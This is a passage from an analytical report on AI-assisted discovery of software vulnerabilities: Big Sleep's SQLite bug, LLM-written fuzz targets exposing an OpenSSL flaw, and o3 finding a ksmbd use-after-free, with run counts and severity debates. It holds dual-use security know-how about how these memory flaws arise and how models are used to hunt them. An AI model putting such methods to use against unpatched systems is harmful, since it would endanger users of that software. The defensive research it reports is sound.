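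Project Zero also suggested that AFL, which had been very effective on SQLite in 2015, had reached a natural saturation point there. Saturation may explain why AFL rarely finds old bugs in SQLite any more, but it is a poor explanation for why AFL missed a bug introduced that August.

### Whether the flaw was in production software

The flaw was new, and nobody had described it publicly, so the model could not have remembered it from its training data. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report. It is less clear whether the flaw was in software that people were using.

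No official release of SQLite contained the flaw, and Google accordingly said that it had not affected SQLite's users. The mistake entered the code nine days after version 3.46.1 came out, and the fix went in 12 days before the next main version, 3.47.0, was released on 21 October. SQLite (2024) lists the improved generate_series among that version's new features. Anyone who built a copy from the development code between the mistake and the fix would have had the flaw, but Google's phrase "widely used real-world software" describes SQLite in general much more accurately than that development code.

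Even if the flaw had made it into a release, it would have affected relatively few people. Applications usually include SQLite as a library, which leaves out generate_series by default. The feature is on by default only in the command-line shell, a separate program for typing queries directly. CXSecurity's *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow*, a copy of Project Zero's bug report, calls the impact "limited" for this reason. An attacker would also have needed a way to make the shell run a malicious query.

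A fix before release is the best possible outcome for users because attackers never get a chance to use the flaw, and Project Zero presented this as the main promise of the method. But the early fix makes the find somewhat less impressive as evidence of the agent's ability. Other researchers have had little time to examine code that has been public for only a few weeks, so the find does not show that the agent could spot something experts had overlooked for years. In July 2025, Google Cloud reported a more urgent case from Big Sleep's later work in SQLite, a vulnerability that attackers already knew of and had been about to use.

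### How serious it was, and who was first

Google's announcement calls the flaw exploitable, while the technical explanation and the bug report call it "likely exploitable". The second wording is more accurate, because Project Zero did not publish an exploit that took control of the program. It showed that the function could corrupt a memory address it was about to use, which is often enough for an attacker to take control.

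The distinction affects Google's claim to have been first. Team Atlanta's AI system had also found a memory error in SQLite two months earlier, and that flaw was in a released version. Google's claim holds only if "exploitable" means something worse than making a program crash. Under the CVE Program's definition, harm to availability is enough, so a crash that an attacker can cause may count as a vulnerability. But Big Sleep's flaw could plausibly have led to much worse than a crash, and Team Atlanta did not claim that its own flaw was especially hard to find. Which system was first has little bearing on what the systems could do.

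Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme at the security company Trend Micro, told IT Brew that the demonstration was impressive but that the flaw was "a relatively simple bug" to find. His biggest reservation was that the agent needed SQLite's full source code. Outsiders can't get that for commercial products such as Windows, so the method would be most useful to the companies that make them. He expected language models to supplement fuzzing and manual review, mainly before software is released.

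### What people did, and how often the agent failed

People chose SQLite, sorted the commits, wrote the instructions and prepared a version of the program in which the mistake would cause an obvious crash. Afterwards, they worked out what the bad write would do in an ordinary build and reported the flaw. The bug report credits Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero, not Big Sleep. But between receiving the commit and producing the explanation, the agent chose which code to read, which tests to write and which table to use. On the published evidence, it did most of the work of finding this flaw.

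The SQLite trial partly tested the agent's ability to decide where to look, a skill that Glazunov and Brand had found puzzles didn't test. The commit narrowed the search, but it might not have been near a flaw, and the agent had to find a function that the commit didn't mention. The agent didn't have to work out how an attacker could reach the flaw, because it could enter queries directly into the program.

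The largest gap in the evidence is the number of failures. Project Zero describes what the model did in runs other than the successful one, but it did not publish how many commits it tried, how many runs it gave each one, or how many runs found nothing or produced a mistaken report. The agent's success rate is therefore unknown.

False reports probably did not burden SQLite's developers much, because an automatic check for a crash, like the one in Naptime, would have filtered out reports of nonexistent flaws. People would still have had to decide which crashes mattered for security.

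The missing number makes it hard to compare the find with Gemini 1.5 Pro's result on Cybench. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each puzzle, while Project Zero could run its agent as often as it liked and publish the best run. Cybench also required a complete solution, whereas Big Sleep needed only a crash and an explanation. Still, the team failed to find the flaw with AFL, even after supplying the right keywords, which suggests that the agent did not find it just by trying enough queries at random. A model that could solve very few professional puzzles had found a real flaw in SQLite at least once, but nobody outside Google could tell how reliably it would do so again.

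Brand told IT Brew that the team wanted to try more complex software, such as operating systems and web browsers. He was cautious about how well the method would work there, saying that many research questions remained open for cases where the vulnerability is "a very small needle in a giant haystack".

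## November 2024: AI-written fuzz targets expose a flaw in OpenSSL

On 20 November 2024, Google reported 26 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Large language models (LLMs) had written or improved the fuzz targets that exposed them. One of the flaws, CVE-2024-9143, was in the OpenSSL encryption library and had probably been there for two decades. Google called it one of the first flaws in critical software "discovered by LLMs".

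In the OpenSSL case, a model wrote the fuzz target and a conventional fuzzer searched for bugs, whereas Big Sleep had analysed SQLite's code and written queries to test a hypothesis about it. OpenSSL's developers received their report on 16 September, about three weeks before SQLite's did, although Google announced the OpenSSL find second.

### How the generator works

Google started the project because its fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, tested too little code. The service covered only around 30% of a project's code on average, according to Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023). Raising coverage required more fuzz targets, and writing them was a lot to ask of maintainers, who are often volunteers.

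Google's generator, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, gradually took over most of the five steps in a developer's fuzzing work:

| Step | August 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a fuzz target | Model | Model |
| Repair errors that stop it compiling | Model | Model |
| Try it briefly and repair mistakes in the target | Developer | Model |
| Run it for longer and triage the crashes | Fuzzer and developer | Fuzzer and model, with human review |
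| Fix the vulnerability | Developer | Developer |

In the 2023 version, a separate program called Fuzz Introspector selected the code to test by finding promising parts of a project that existing targets barely reached. The generator put that code into a prompt, and the model wrote a target. The generator then compiled and ran the target and measured whether it reached any new lines of code. If the target didn't compile, the generator sent the error messages back to the model to get a revised version.

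At first, the model's code wouldn't compile. After Google revised the prompts several times, projects gained between 1.5% and 31% in coverage. The best-known example was tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where coverage rose from 38% to 69% of lines without human help. Google estimated that a person would need at least a day to match this, and several years to do the same for every project in OSS-Fuzz.

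Google also tried the generator on OpenSSL in 2023. One of the targets rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a flaw in code that no earlier target had reached. The flaw was already public, so finding it only tested the method, but the result suggested that other code in OpenSSL was also untested.

Google released the generator as open-source software in January 2024, alongside *Scaling security with AI* (2024). In a trial that month on more than 1,300 test cases from 297 projects, the generator produced useful targets for 160 projects. Google couldn't get a working target for many of the others.

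The model sometimes failed because it lacked information about the project and made up the missing details. The early prompts were simple, with a few fixed examples. Google later built an index of the projects in OSS-Fuzz so that the generator could add the relevant type definitions, the project's calls to the function, and any existing unit tests (small programs that check one piece of code). Unit tests are particularly helpful because they contain working examples of how to call the function.

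Google published part of a prompt for a function that decodes base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text. The prompt contains the function's source code, the code that refers to it, and instructions to write a fuzz target that compiles and calls the function. The instructions don't include looking for a flaw.

In one published example of the repair loop, the model had used a data type called MultiPartFile that didn't exist in the library, and the generator returned the compiler's errors so that the model could correct them. Another target compiled but crashed because it tried to open data in an SQLite table that hadn't been created. The model identified the problem and added a command to create the table first.

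This second kind of repair matters because a faulty target can cause a crash that looks like a bug in the project. In an example from snappy, a compression library, the sanitizer reported a use-after-free. Google gave the model the crash report, the target and the relevant source code, and asked it whether the target or the project was at fault. The model correctly identified the target as the cause, because it had freed data that snappy still needed to read.

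Google did not publish how often the model got such decisions right, and one successful example is little evidence of its accuracy. People still reviewed the results before reporting them. Google thought its existing results probably contained more vulnerabilities, which suggests that checking crashes now slowed the work more than producing them did.

### What the new targets found

By November 2024, the generator had increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects by a total of more than 370,000 lines of code, an average of about 1,400 per project. The gains were very uneven. Google's list of results includes 34,493 new lines in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, where the existing targets had covered none.

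The most striking figure in the announcement is a 7,000% increase in coverage for one project, from 77 lines to 5,434. The gain in lines is real, but the percentage mainly reflects how little testing the project had before. The old targets had compiled only 210 lines of its code, so almost any competent new target would have produced an enormous percentage increase.

The 26 vulnerabilities are harder to assess because Google's announcement describes only two of them in any detail. They came from projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours, so they weren't just the first bugs any fuzzer would hit. A later version of the list has 30 entries, under the looser label "bugs/vulnerabilities". Nineteen are reads outside a buffer, which can crash a program or leak data but usually give an attacker less than a write outside a buffer would. Four are in the same multimedia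 project, gpac. Only the OpenSSL entry has a CVE number, and seven entries omit the project's name.

It is also unclear which model wrote the targets. SC Media's *Google's AI-powered fuzzing tool discovers 26 new vulnerabilities* states that Google used code-bison, an older model for writing code, in all 26 cases. This may well be right, but Google's own pages don't confirm it. Google's announcement names no model, and its list gives only "Vertex AI", Google's cloud platform for AI models, which offered both code-bison and Gemini.

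If it was code-bison, the model was older than all eight that Zhang and colleagues tested on Cybench.

### A flaw in code that fuzzers had already covered

A fuzz target written by a model exposed a new vulnerability in cJSON, a library for reading the JSON data format. OSS-Fuzz had already been testing the affected function with a target written by a person. Some of the other new finds came from code that nobody had fuzzed before.

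This can happen because a function often behaves differently depending on its settings. Suppose a function reads text and takes an option for how strictly to check it, and a developer writes a target that always uses the strict setting. The fuzzer may eventually run every line of the function and report full coverage, but it will never try malformed text with the lenient setting, and the flaw may appear only with that combination. Google gives the general explanation that different flags and configurations can trigger different behaviour, but does not say what was special about the new cJSON target.

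The cJSON flaw therefore shows that coverage figures don't fully measure a fuzz target's value. Reaching new lines doesn't guarantee finding new flaws, and a second target can be worth having even if it adds no lines. A model might also be useful just because it writes a target differently from the last person who tried, which doesn't take great insight into security.

AI-written fuzz targets had exposed flaws in less prominent software months before both the OpenSSL and SQLite finds. Dark Reading's *Google Open Sources AI-Boosted Fuzzing Framework* mentions flaws that the generator had helped to find in cJSON and in libplist, a library for Apple's property-list files.

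### A missing "+ 1"

The OpenSSL flaw was in code for elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses the arithmetic of certain curves to create encryption keys and digital signatures. This arithmetic takes place in a finite set of numbers, so software must bring any result that is too large back into range, as 15:00 becomes 3 on a twelve-hour clock. For most curves, it divides by a large prime number and keeps the remainder. For a rarer kind, called binary curves, it treats numbers as polynomials (expressions such as x⁴ + x + 1) and divides by a fixed polynomial instead.

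OpenSSL receives the fixed polynomial as a row of bits, with a 1 for each power of x that appears in it. For x⁴ + x + 1, the row is 10011. A function called BN_GF2m_poly2arr converts the row into a list of the powers (here 4, 1 and 0) and adds −1 to mark the end. Another function then uses the list to do the division.

The second function relies on the list containing a 0, which stands for the "+ 1" at the end of the polynomial. Polynomials in the standard format always end in "+ 1". But OpenSSL also let programs supply their own polynomial directly, and never checked for the "+ 1". For x⁴ + x² + x, the list would be 4, 2, 1 and the end marker, with no 0. The division could then read and write outside its arrays.

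The main fix is a small change by Dukhovni (2024) in *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse*. The old code rejected only the number zero. The new code rejects every even number, which includes any row of bits without the "+ 1", because such a row ends in 0. Dukhovni also made the function reject extremely large polynomials, which could tie up the processor, and added tests for these cases. The patch is dated 19 September, three days after the report, and OpenSSL published it with a security advisory on 16 October.

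Google's estimate of two decades fits the age of the code. Sun Microsystems contributed it, and the copyright notice in OpenSSL's *bn_gf2m.c* is dated 2002. Unlike the SQLite flaw, this one was in released software. According to OpenSSL (2024), it affected versions 1.0.2, 1.1.1 and 3.0 to 3.3.

In 2015, OpenSSL's developers fixed an infinite loop in this file that malformed curve parameters could cause. They already knew that bad parameters were a danger in this part of the code, but they missed this flaw. In that respect, the find is more impressive than Big Sleep's discovery of a mistake only a few weeks old.

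The code was old, but experts may not have studied it closely. Binary curves were unpopular, and some developers had given up on them. In 2023, developers of the operating system OpenBSD, who maintain their own offshoot of OpenSSL, deleted their copy of the file, *bn_gf2m.c*, and wrote in its log, "GF2m bites the dust. It won't be missed."

It is slightly unclear how new the flaw was. Dukhovni wrote in a note on the patch that somebody had earlier reported "a closely related issue", but didn't explain how close the two were. The copy kept by openSUSE links to that report in OpenSSL's public bug tracker. OpenSSL's developers evidently considered Google's find a separate flaw, because they gave it its own CVE number and credited the generator.

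### Low, medium or high?

OpenSSL rated the flaw low severity and did not immediately issue a new release. It said an invalid memory write might let an attacker run code on a remote machine, but thought it unlikely that any application was vulnerable.

Most protocols let programs pick only from a list of named curves, whose polynomials are already fixed. Some let the other side send its own parameters, but in a standard format, X9.62, that has no way to leave out the "+ 1". The certificates that websites use to prove their identity also use X9.62. An application would be vulnerable only if it accepted parameters from an untrusted source in what OpenSSL called an "exotic" format, and OpenSSL knew of no protocol that used one.

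Other organisations rated the flaw quite differently. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a CVSS score of 4.3 to the public record. SUSE, a Linux distributor, scored it at 7.0 and called it "moderate". Kunz (2024) asked OpenSSL and SUSE about the difference on a public security mailing list.

They replied to him privately. Kunz reported the next day that OpenSSL doesn't use CVSS. It considers both how bad a flaw is and how likely anyone is to exploit it, and here the likelihood was extremely low. SUSE had applied the standard CVSS formula, which takes almost no account of that likelihood beyond whether an attack would be difficult.

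The scores also rest on different assumptions about the harm. Red Hat, another Linux company, gives a fourth assessment in *CVE-2024-9143*, with a preliminary score of 3.7.

| Organisation | Rating | CVSS 3.1 score | Difficulty of attack | Assumed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Low | None | Needs a very unusual application | Crash, possibly remote control |
| Red Hat | None given | 3.7 | High | Minor disruption |
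| CISA | Medium | 4.3 | Low, but attacker needs some access rights | Minor tampering with data |
| SUSE | Moderate, later important | 7.0 | High | Serious disruption, minor leaks and tampering |

CISA's score is the hardest to defend because CISA rated the flaw as easy to exploit but unable to disrupt the program at all, although a crash is the most obvious result of a write outside an array. The score still seems to have influenced the coverage. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered bug hunting tool finds a host of concerning open source* described the flaw as medium-severity.

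SUSE's 7.0 rating is a reasonable description of what could happen to an application that accepted bad parameters, but it isn't a good guide to how many users were in danger, even among SUSE's own customers. SUSE lists most of its enterprise packages as unaffected, and Red Hat's main Linux system was safe because the company had never enabled binary curves in it.

OpenSSL's rating is the most useful one for most people because it considers whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The rating is limited because nobody can survey every program that uses OpenSSL. Many kinds of equipment include the library, and GCVE's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024) lists a Siemens industrial controller among the affected products. The controller contained the faulty code, but that doesn't mean anyone could attack it.

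### Whether a language model discovered it

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024), credits the discovery to "Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen", the whole generator, rather than to a person or a model. This is more accurate than Google's description, "discovered by LLMs", because several parts of the system contributed.

Software picked the function to test, following rules that Google had written, and the model wrote the fuzz target. The fuzzer varied the inputs until one caused a bad memory access, which a sanitizer detected. The model could help sort real crashes from mistakes in the target, but people still checked the result. Dukhovni worked out what OpenSSL should have been checking and fixed the flaw.

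There is a decent case for giving the model most of the credit anyway. When a person writes a new fuzz target and the fuzzer finds a flaw, people usually say that the person found it. OSS-Fuzz already had the fuzzer, the sanitizer and plenty of computing time. What it lacked was a target that exercised this code in the right way, and Google believed that none of the existing human-written ones could have exposed the flaw. (That is a claim about the targets people had written, not about what people could have written. An engineer who decided to fuzz binary curves might have found the flaw in an afternoon.)

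The model didn't need to notice anything wrong to write the target. Given the kind of prompt Google published, it would presumably have written much the same target for a version of the function without the flaw. A target that finds nothing can be as good as one that exposes a twenty-year-old vulnerability, because the result depends on the code the model is given.

The OpenSSL find is evidence that a model could call unfamiliar C code correctly, with some help from compiler errors, but not that it understood binary curves or could have found the missing check by reading the code. Cybench tested something closer to finding flaws by reading. A model could do badly on it and still write excellent fuzz targets, so the find doesn't show that Cybench underestimated how well models solve security problems.

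The OpenSSL finding is evidence that a model can fail most puzzles of this kind and still help find flaws in real software. The model only had to write fuzz targets, a tedious programming job that people had been neglecting, and the fuzzer did the repeated testing. A test that gives the model only a command line won't measure this kind of usefulness. This also matters for estimates of risk, because anyone could download the generator, including people who don't intend to report what they find.

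The method's efficiency is unclear because Google did not publish how many targets the model wrote for OpenSSL, how much computing time they used, or how many false crashes people had to discard. The announcement also includes no comparison with targets from an automatic generator that uses no language model, so it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from testing previously neglected code.

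Google planned to give the model more of the work by letting it choose its own steps and use tools such as a debugger, which would make it more like Big Sleep. Google had found that models were more likely to reach a correct result with such tools. In the later list of 30 finds, Google attributes one, a use-after-free in an unnamed project, to an agent.

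## May 2025: o3 reports a flaw in the Linux kernel's SMB server

On 22 May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan announced that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he put source code and instructions into a prompt, sent it to o3 100 times, and looked through the answers. The model had no debugger, fuzzer or code browser.

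The experiment therefore tested whether a language model can find a vulnerability just by reading code, a question the SQLite and OpenSSL finds had left open. Big Sleep recognised the SQLite flaw only after an assertion had failed, and the model in the OpenSSL case only wrote a fuzz target. Heelan also published how many runs he made, so readers can estimate how often o3 succeeded.

The flaw was in ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the kernel and uses SMB, the protocol Windows computers use to share files over a network. Samba, the better-known Linux server for SMB, runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. A memory error in ksmbd is potentially worse than one in Samba because the kernel controls the whole machine.

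Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand, partly to take a break from building tools around language models. When o3 came out, he decided to test it on flaws he had already found.

### A flaw Heelan had found by hand

His test flaw, CVE-2025-37778, was a use-after-free in the code that logs users in through Kerberos, a network authentication system. Each client's session in ksmbd holds the address of a record describing the user. If a client logged in again on an already valid session, ksmbd freed the old record and called another function to provide a new one. But according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail* (2025), that function could return without providing one, and the login code would then use the record it had just freed.

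To find this flaw, a reader has to work out how the session can already be valid, notice that the second function sometimes doesn't replace the record, and find the later code that uses the record. Heelan considered this hard enough to be interesting but "not insanely complicated". He could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan wanted to select the code by a rule that an automated tool could also follow. He took the code that handles login requests, then added the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on to a depth of three. He also included the code that receives requests and closes connections. The selection came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. However, he chose a depth of three because this flaw required it, and a tool searching for an unknown flaw would have no such basis for choosing a depth.

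The prompt briefly described ksmbd and asked for use-after-free flaws. To discourage false reports, Heelan told the model in *system_prompt_uafs.prompt* to trace the path from the entry point to the flaw, check every condition along it, and report nothing rather than a hypothetical flaw. He compared writing these instructions to "saying a prayer" and hadn't tested whether they helped.

In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times and concluded 66 times that there was no bug. Heelan counted 28 false positives. He doesn't explain why these figures add up to 102, but a couple of runs may have produced both a correct report and a false one.

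Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come first on Cybench, never found it. Heelan called o3 a two- to threefold improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the evidence for that is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five if the two models were equally good. The gap between o3's 8 successful runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0 is much less likely to be due to chance.

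The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. Heelan observed that o3's answers read like finished bug reports, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's read like a work log. KTibow, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, suggested that Heelan hadn't given Claude a separate space to reason before it answered.

### A new flaw in a larger input

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's command handlers, the functions that carry out clients' requests, instead of just the login handler. With the surrounding code, the input was about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. If o3 could analyze this much code, a tool could simply give it whole files.

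With the larger input, o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Heelan had expected some decline, since models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. But the larger input also included code that wasn't in the first experiment, including the handler for logging off. One of o3's reports described a flaw in that handler that Heelan didn't know about, now called CVE-2025-37899.

The flaw involves two connections that share one session, which newer versions of SMB allow. When a log-off request arrived on one connection, ksmbd waited for other requests on that connection to finish, but not for requests on the other connection. It then freed the user record. Code still handling a request on the other connection could go on to use the record after it had been freed.

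ksmbd did have some protection against this kind of mistake. It kept a count of how many requests were using a session, so that it wouldn't free the session too early. But it kept no such count for the user record inside the session.

This flaw is difficult to spot because each piece of code looks reasonable on its own. The log-off handler even cleared the record's address after freeing it, a common precaution against using freed memory. To find the flaw, a reader has to know that two threads (sequences of instructions that run at the same time) can reach the same record, and consider what one thread might do between two lines of the other.

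The Kerberos flaw required less of this, since someone reading the code could find it by following a single login request. Code coverage would help a fuzzer as little with the flaw that depends on two overlapping requests as it did with the SQLite flaw, because the same lines run whether or not the requests overlap.

o3's report identified the two connections, the missing count and the lines that freed the record. It also explained that the outcome would depend on timing. The second thread might use memory that the kernel had already given to something else, or it might find the cleared address and crash. Heelan knew of no earlier public case in which a language model had found a flaw of this kind. The report claimed that an attacker could run code inside the kernel, but Heelan's post includes no exploit that demonstrates this.

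### The mistake in Heelan's own fix

When Heelan read the report, he realised that he had fixed the Kerberos flaw incorrectly. His first fix, described in *ksmbd* (Heelan, 2025) as correcting a "dangling pointer", freed the record and then immediately cleared its address. The log-off handler already did this and was still unsafe, because another connection could use the freed record in the short gap between the two steps.

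Heelan knew that connections could share a session but hadn't thought of it when he fixed the login code. He had used session sharing in an earlier ksmbd flaw, and a ksmbd patch by Jeon credits him with reporting a similar timing error between connections.

Heelan went back through o3's answers from the first experiment. Some proposed the same inadequate fix, but others had pointed out that clearing the address wasn't enough, because two connections could share the session. He wrote that, in theory, he would have done a better job if he had used o3 to find and fix the flaw from the start. He doubted this would have happened in practice, because there were so many false reports that he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice the problem with the fix.

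His second fix stopped the login code from freeing an existing record. If the session already has a user, ksmbd compares the new login with it, rejects the login if the users differ, and discards only the new copy. To fix logging off, Heelan simply deleted the four lines that freed the record and cleared its address.

| CVE number | Flaw | How it came to light | Fix in the kernel's code | Number published |
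|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-37778 | Login code may use a record it has freed | Heelan's manual audit | 15 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-37924 | First fix leaves a gap between freeing and clearing | Heelan, after reading o3's report | By 25 April 2025 | 20 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-37899 | Log-off frees a record another connection is using | o3's report | 25 April 2025 | 20 May 2025 |

NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail* lists the leftover problem in the login code under its own number. The work therefore produced three CVE numbers, but o3 discovered only one of the flaws without Heelan finding it first or making the connection himself.

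### Who was at risk

The log-off flaw was in released versions of the kernel. Kalashnikov later adapted the fix for the older 6.6 series, which still needed it. But not every Linux computer runs ksmbd. The Linux kernel documentation's *KSMBD* page shows it as an optional feature labelled "experimental", and the server doesn't work until an administrator starts a separate helper program. Commenters on Hacker News wondered who used it in production, and one suggested it was used on very fast networks, where Samba is slower.

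Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three severity scores for the new flaw: a preliminary 4.7 from Red Hat, 7.8 from the National Vulnerability Database and 8.8 from the public CVE record. All three are for an attacker who already has some access rights. Red Hat's score is based on a difficult attack that can only cause a crash, while the other two are based on an easy attack that can completely compromise the machine.

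Only the 8.8 score is based on an attack over the network, which is the more sensible assumption for a file server. But the attack depends on two requests overlapping at the right moment, so Red Hat is probably right that it would be difficult. Combining these two assumptions and keeping the worst-case harm gives a score of 7.5 under the standard formula.

### How many runs it takes

A success rate of 8% sounds poor, but repeating the prompt helps a lot. If each run has the same chance *p* of finding a flaw, and the runs are independent, then each run misses it with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* runs miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it at least once is:

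1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.08, ten runs have a 57% chance of success. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 50% and a 95% chance of success, at the rates Heelan observed for the known flaw.

| Model and input | Success rate per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8% | 9 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,300 lines | 3% | 23 | 99 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1% | 69 | 299 |

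These figures are imprecise. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%, so a 95% chance of at least one success could take between 19 and 85 runs. The number of runs needed is much less certain with one success in 100. The true rate could be as high as 5.4%, which would require 54 runs, or as low as 0.025%, which would require nearly 12,000.

The rate for the new flaw is uncertain for another reason. Willison (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, reported that o3 found it in 1 of the 100 runs. But in his post, Heelan gives that figure for the known flaw and mentions only "a report" of the new one, without a count. If the rate was 1%, he had a 37% chance of not finding the new flaw in 100 runs, and might then have concluded that o3 couldn't find such a flaw.

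Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result doesn't rule out some ability to find the Kerberos flaw, because a model with a 3% chance per run would find nothing in 100 runs about one time in twenty. In Cybench's main results, models had only one attempt per puzzle, so a model with o3's 8% success rate would fail 92% of the time.

Repeating the search doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding the flaw. A researcher looking for unknown flaws also can't use the formula to decide when to stop, because the researcher doesn't know *p*, or even whether there is a flaw to find.

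### The cost of false reports

Running a prompt 299 times is easy to automate, and at 100,000 tokens per run, the inputs would total about 30 million tokens. Deciding which of the resulting reports were true took Heelan more effort.

In the first experiment, o3 produced 28 false reports and 8 correct ones, or 3.5 false reports for each correct one. For the search that found the new flaw, Heelan put the ratio at about 50 to 1. He doesn't explain how he counted, but the ratio gives a rough idea of the work involved. At that ratio and a success rate of 1%, 299 runs would produce about three correct reports and 150 false ones. If a specialist needed half an hour to dismiss each false report, all 150 would take 75 hours.

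This may still be worthwhile for a serious flaw in the kernel. One Hacker News commenter thought 1 in 50 was a great ratio for something so hard to find. But it would be a poor ratio for a volunteer maintainer who receives all the reports unsolicited.

Heelan claims that o3 has a "reasonable chance" of solving a problem that fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In his own test, on about a third that much code, a single answer was right 8% of the time. The claim is fair if the user can run the model repeatedly and recognise the right answer.

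An automatic check would reduce the work of reviewing reports. Naptime had one, and a commenter called moyix suggested something similar for ksmbd. A model could write inputs and send them to an unmodified server running with KASAN, a tool that detects memory errors in the kernel. A detected error would confirm a correct report without relying on anyone's opinion. The check would be less good at disproving a false report, because a test for a timing flaw may fail only because the two requests didn't overlap.

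In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan later argued that people could already "trade tokens for real results" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He thought a task could scale this way only if the agent had a fast and accurate way to check its work without a human. His experiment with o3 had no such check, so his own time limited how far he could scale it.

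### What Heelan supplied

o3 received no tools, but it did receive a lot of help from someone who knew the code well. Heelan supplied:

- the target, a small part of the kernel in which he had already found several flaws
- the type of flaw to look for
- a selection of the relevant code, including the parts that set up and close connections
- background on how ksmbd works and what an attacker might be able to do
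- the judgement that one report among many was correct.

Hacker News commenter Retr0id noted that Heelan was "deeply familiar with this codebase" and so well placed to sort the reports. Heelan had worked with shared sessions before and could recognise a plausible explanation involving them. Someone without that experience might have discarded the correct report along with the false ones.

Still, Heelan didn't know about the log-off flaw, so he couldn't have tailored the second selection of code to it. The log-off handler was there because he included all the handlers. o3 had to find the few relevant lines among about 12,000 and connect them with code that handled other requests. The discovery is therefore better evidence of o3's ability than the benchmark, even though o3 may have found the flaw only once.

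It's harder to judge how typical the result was. Heelan's post gives figures for only one known flaw, and he planned to report o3's performance on his other ksmbd flaws in a later post. A researcher who tries a model on several problems will naturally write first about the most interesting result.

### Whether the resemblance matters

A commenter whom Heelan addresses as Ryan objected that the new flaw was "semantically related" to the benchmark. He wasn't surprised that o3 had produced it, and argued that language models only predict sequences of characters and don't understand code. In his view, Heelan made the discovery himself while reviewing the model's wrong answers.

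Both flaws involve freeing the same user record too early. The resemblance mostly reflects where Heelan had told o3 to look. His prompt asked for use-after-free flaws in general, which include this kind of error, but he hadn't shown o3 the Kerberos flaw as an example to imitate. In Big Sleep's variant analysis, by contrast, the agent started from a specific past change.

o3 may also have learned from earlier flaws in ksmbd. Jeon had fixed one in which logging off on one connection freed an object that another connection was using, and Jeon (2024) fixed another use-after-free involving log-off. If descriptions of these repairs were in o3's training data, it needn't have come up with the general idea by itself. It would still have had to notice that the user record remained unprotected, which the people who made the earlier repairs had missed.

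Heelan replied that he wasn't claiming o3 had human-like understanding, and that readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", but he didn't directly address the point about resemblance. He found it more useful to treat a language model like a fuzzer, as something that samples from a range of possible outputs. In his view, it doesn't matter that 99% of the results are nonsense if there is a way to check them.

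This answers the argument about understanding well, because a correct report is just as useful to a maintainer whatever produced it. It is weaker evidence that o3 would find flaws unlike those its user already had in mind. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that o3 could sometimes find a subtle flaw of a specified type in code that an expert had selected.

### GPT-5 on the same benchmark

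In August 2025, a developer known as noperator tried to find the Kerberos flaw more reliably with OpenAI's newer GPT-5. In *slice*, noperator first ran CodeQL, a conventional analysis tool, on all of ksmbd's server code, about 26,400 lines, so that GPT-5 wouldn't have to read it all. CodeQL listed 1,722 places where the code might use memory after freeing it. noperator cut the list to 217 by limiting how far apart the relevant functions could be.

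A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then checked whether each candidate made basic sense and usually kept eight or nine, which GPT-5 examined more deeply. The system found the Kerberos flaw in all ten runs, at an average cost of $3.35. In one run, it also reported a second possible flaw, which noperator hadn't yet reviewed.

This is a large improvement on 8 successes in 100 and dozens of false reports, though ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 74%. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because noperator changed the whole method and knew which flaw the system was supposed to find. The standard CodeQL searches had missed the flaw, so noperator wrote a broader one and confirmed that its results included it. Nobody could have made that check for an unknown flaw.

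noperator didn't test the system on the log-off flaw, and it might well have failed. Its first model asked whether the program could reach the use of a record by continuing from the point where it freed it. In the log-off flaw, a different thread uses the record, so there may be no such path to follow.

Later discoveries suggest that o3's report wasn't a fluke. InfoQ (2026) lists ksmbd among the parts of the kernel where the researcher Nicholas Carlini confirmed vulnerabilities with an AI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes another timing-dependent use-after-free, which an intern at the security firm STAR Labs found with AI assistance while working on the kernel for the first time.

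## June 2025 to March 2026: repeated finds in the same projects

Between June 2025 and March 2026, AI systems found further flaws in SQLite, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. The earlier success in each project could have been luck, and each had depended on an assertion that failed at the right moment, a fuzzer, or an expert's choice of code. Most of the later searches covered much more code, and some had very little guidance. They also included the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, published how many of the reports it received were security flaws.

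### SQLite: a flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another memory flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, this time in released software. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) lists all versions before 3.50.2 as affected, and Siemens has since added several of its products to the record.

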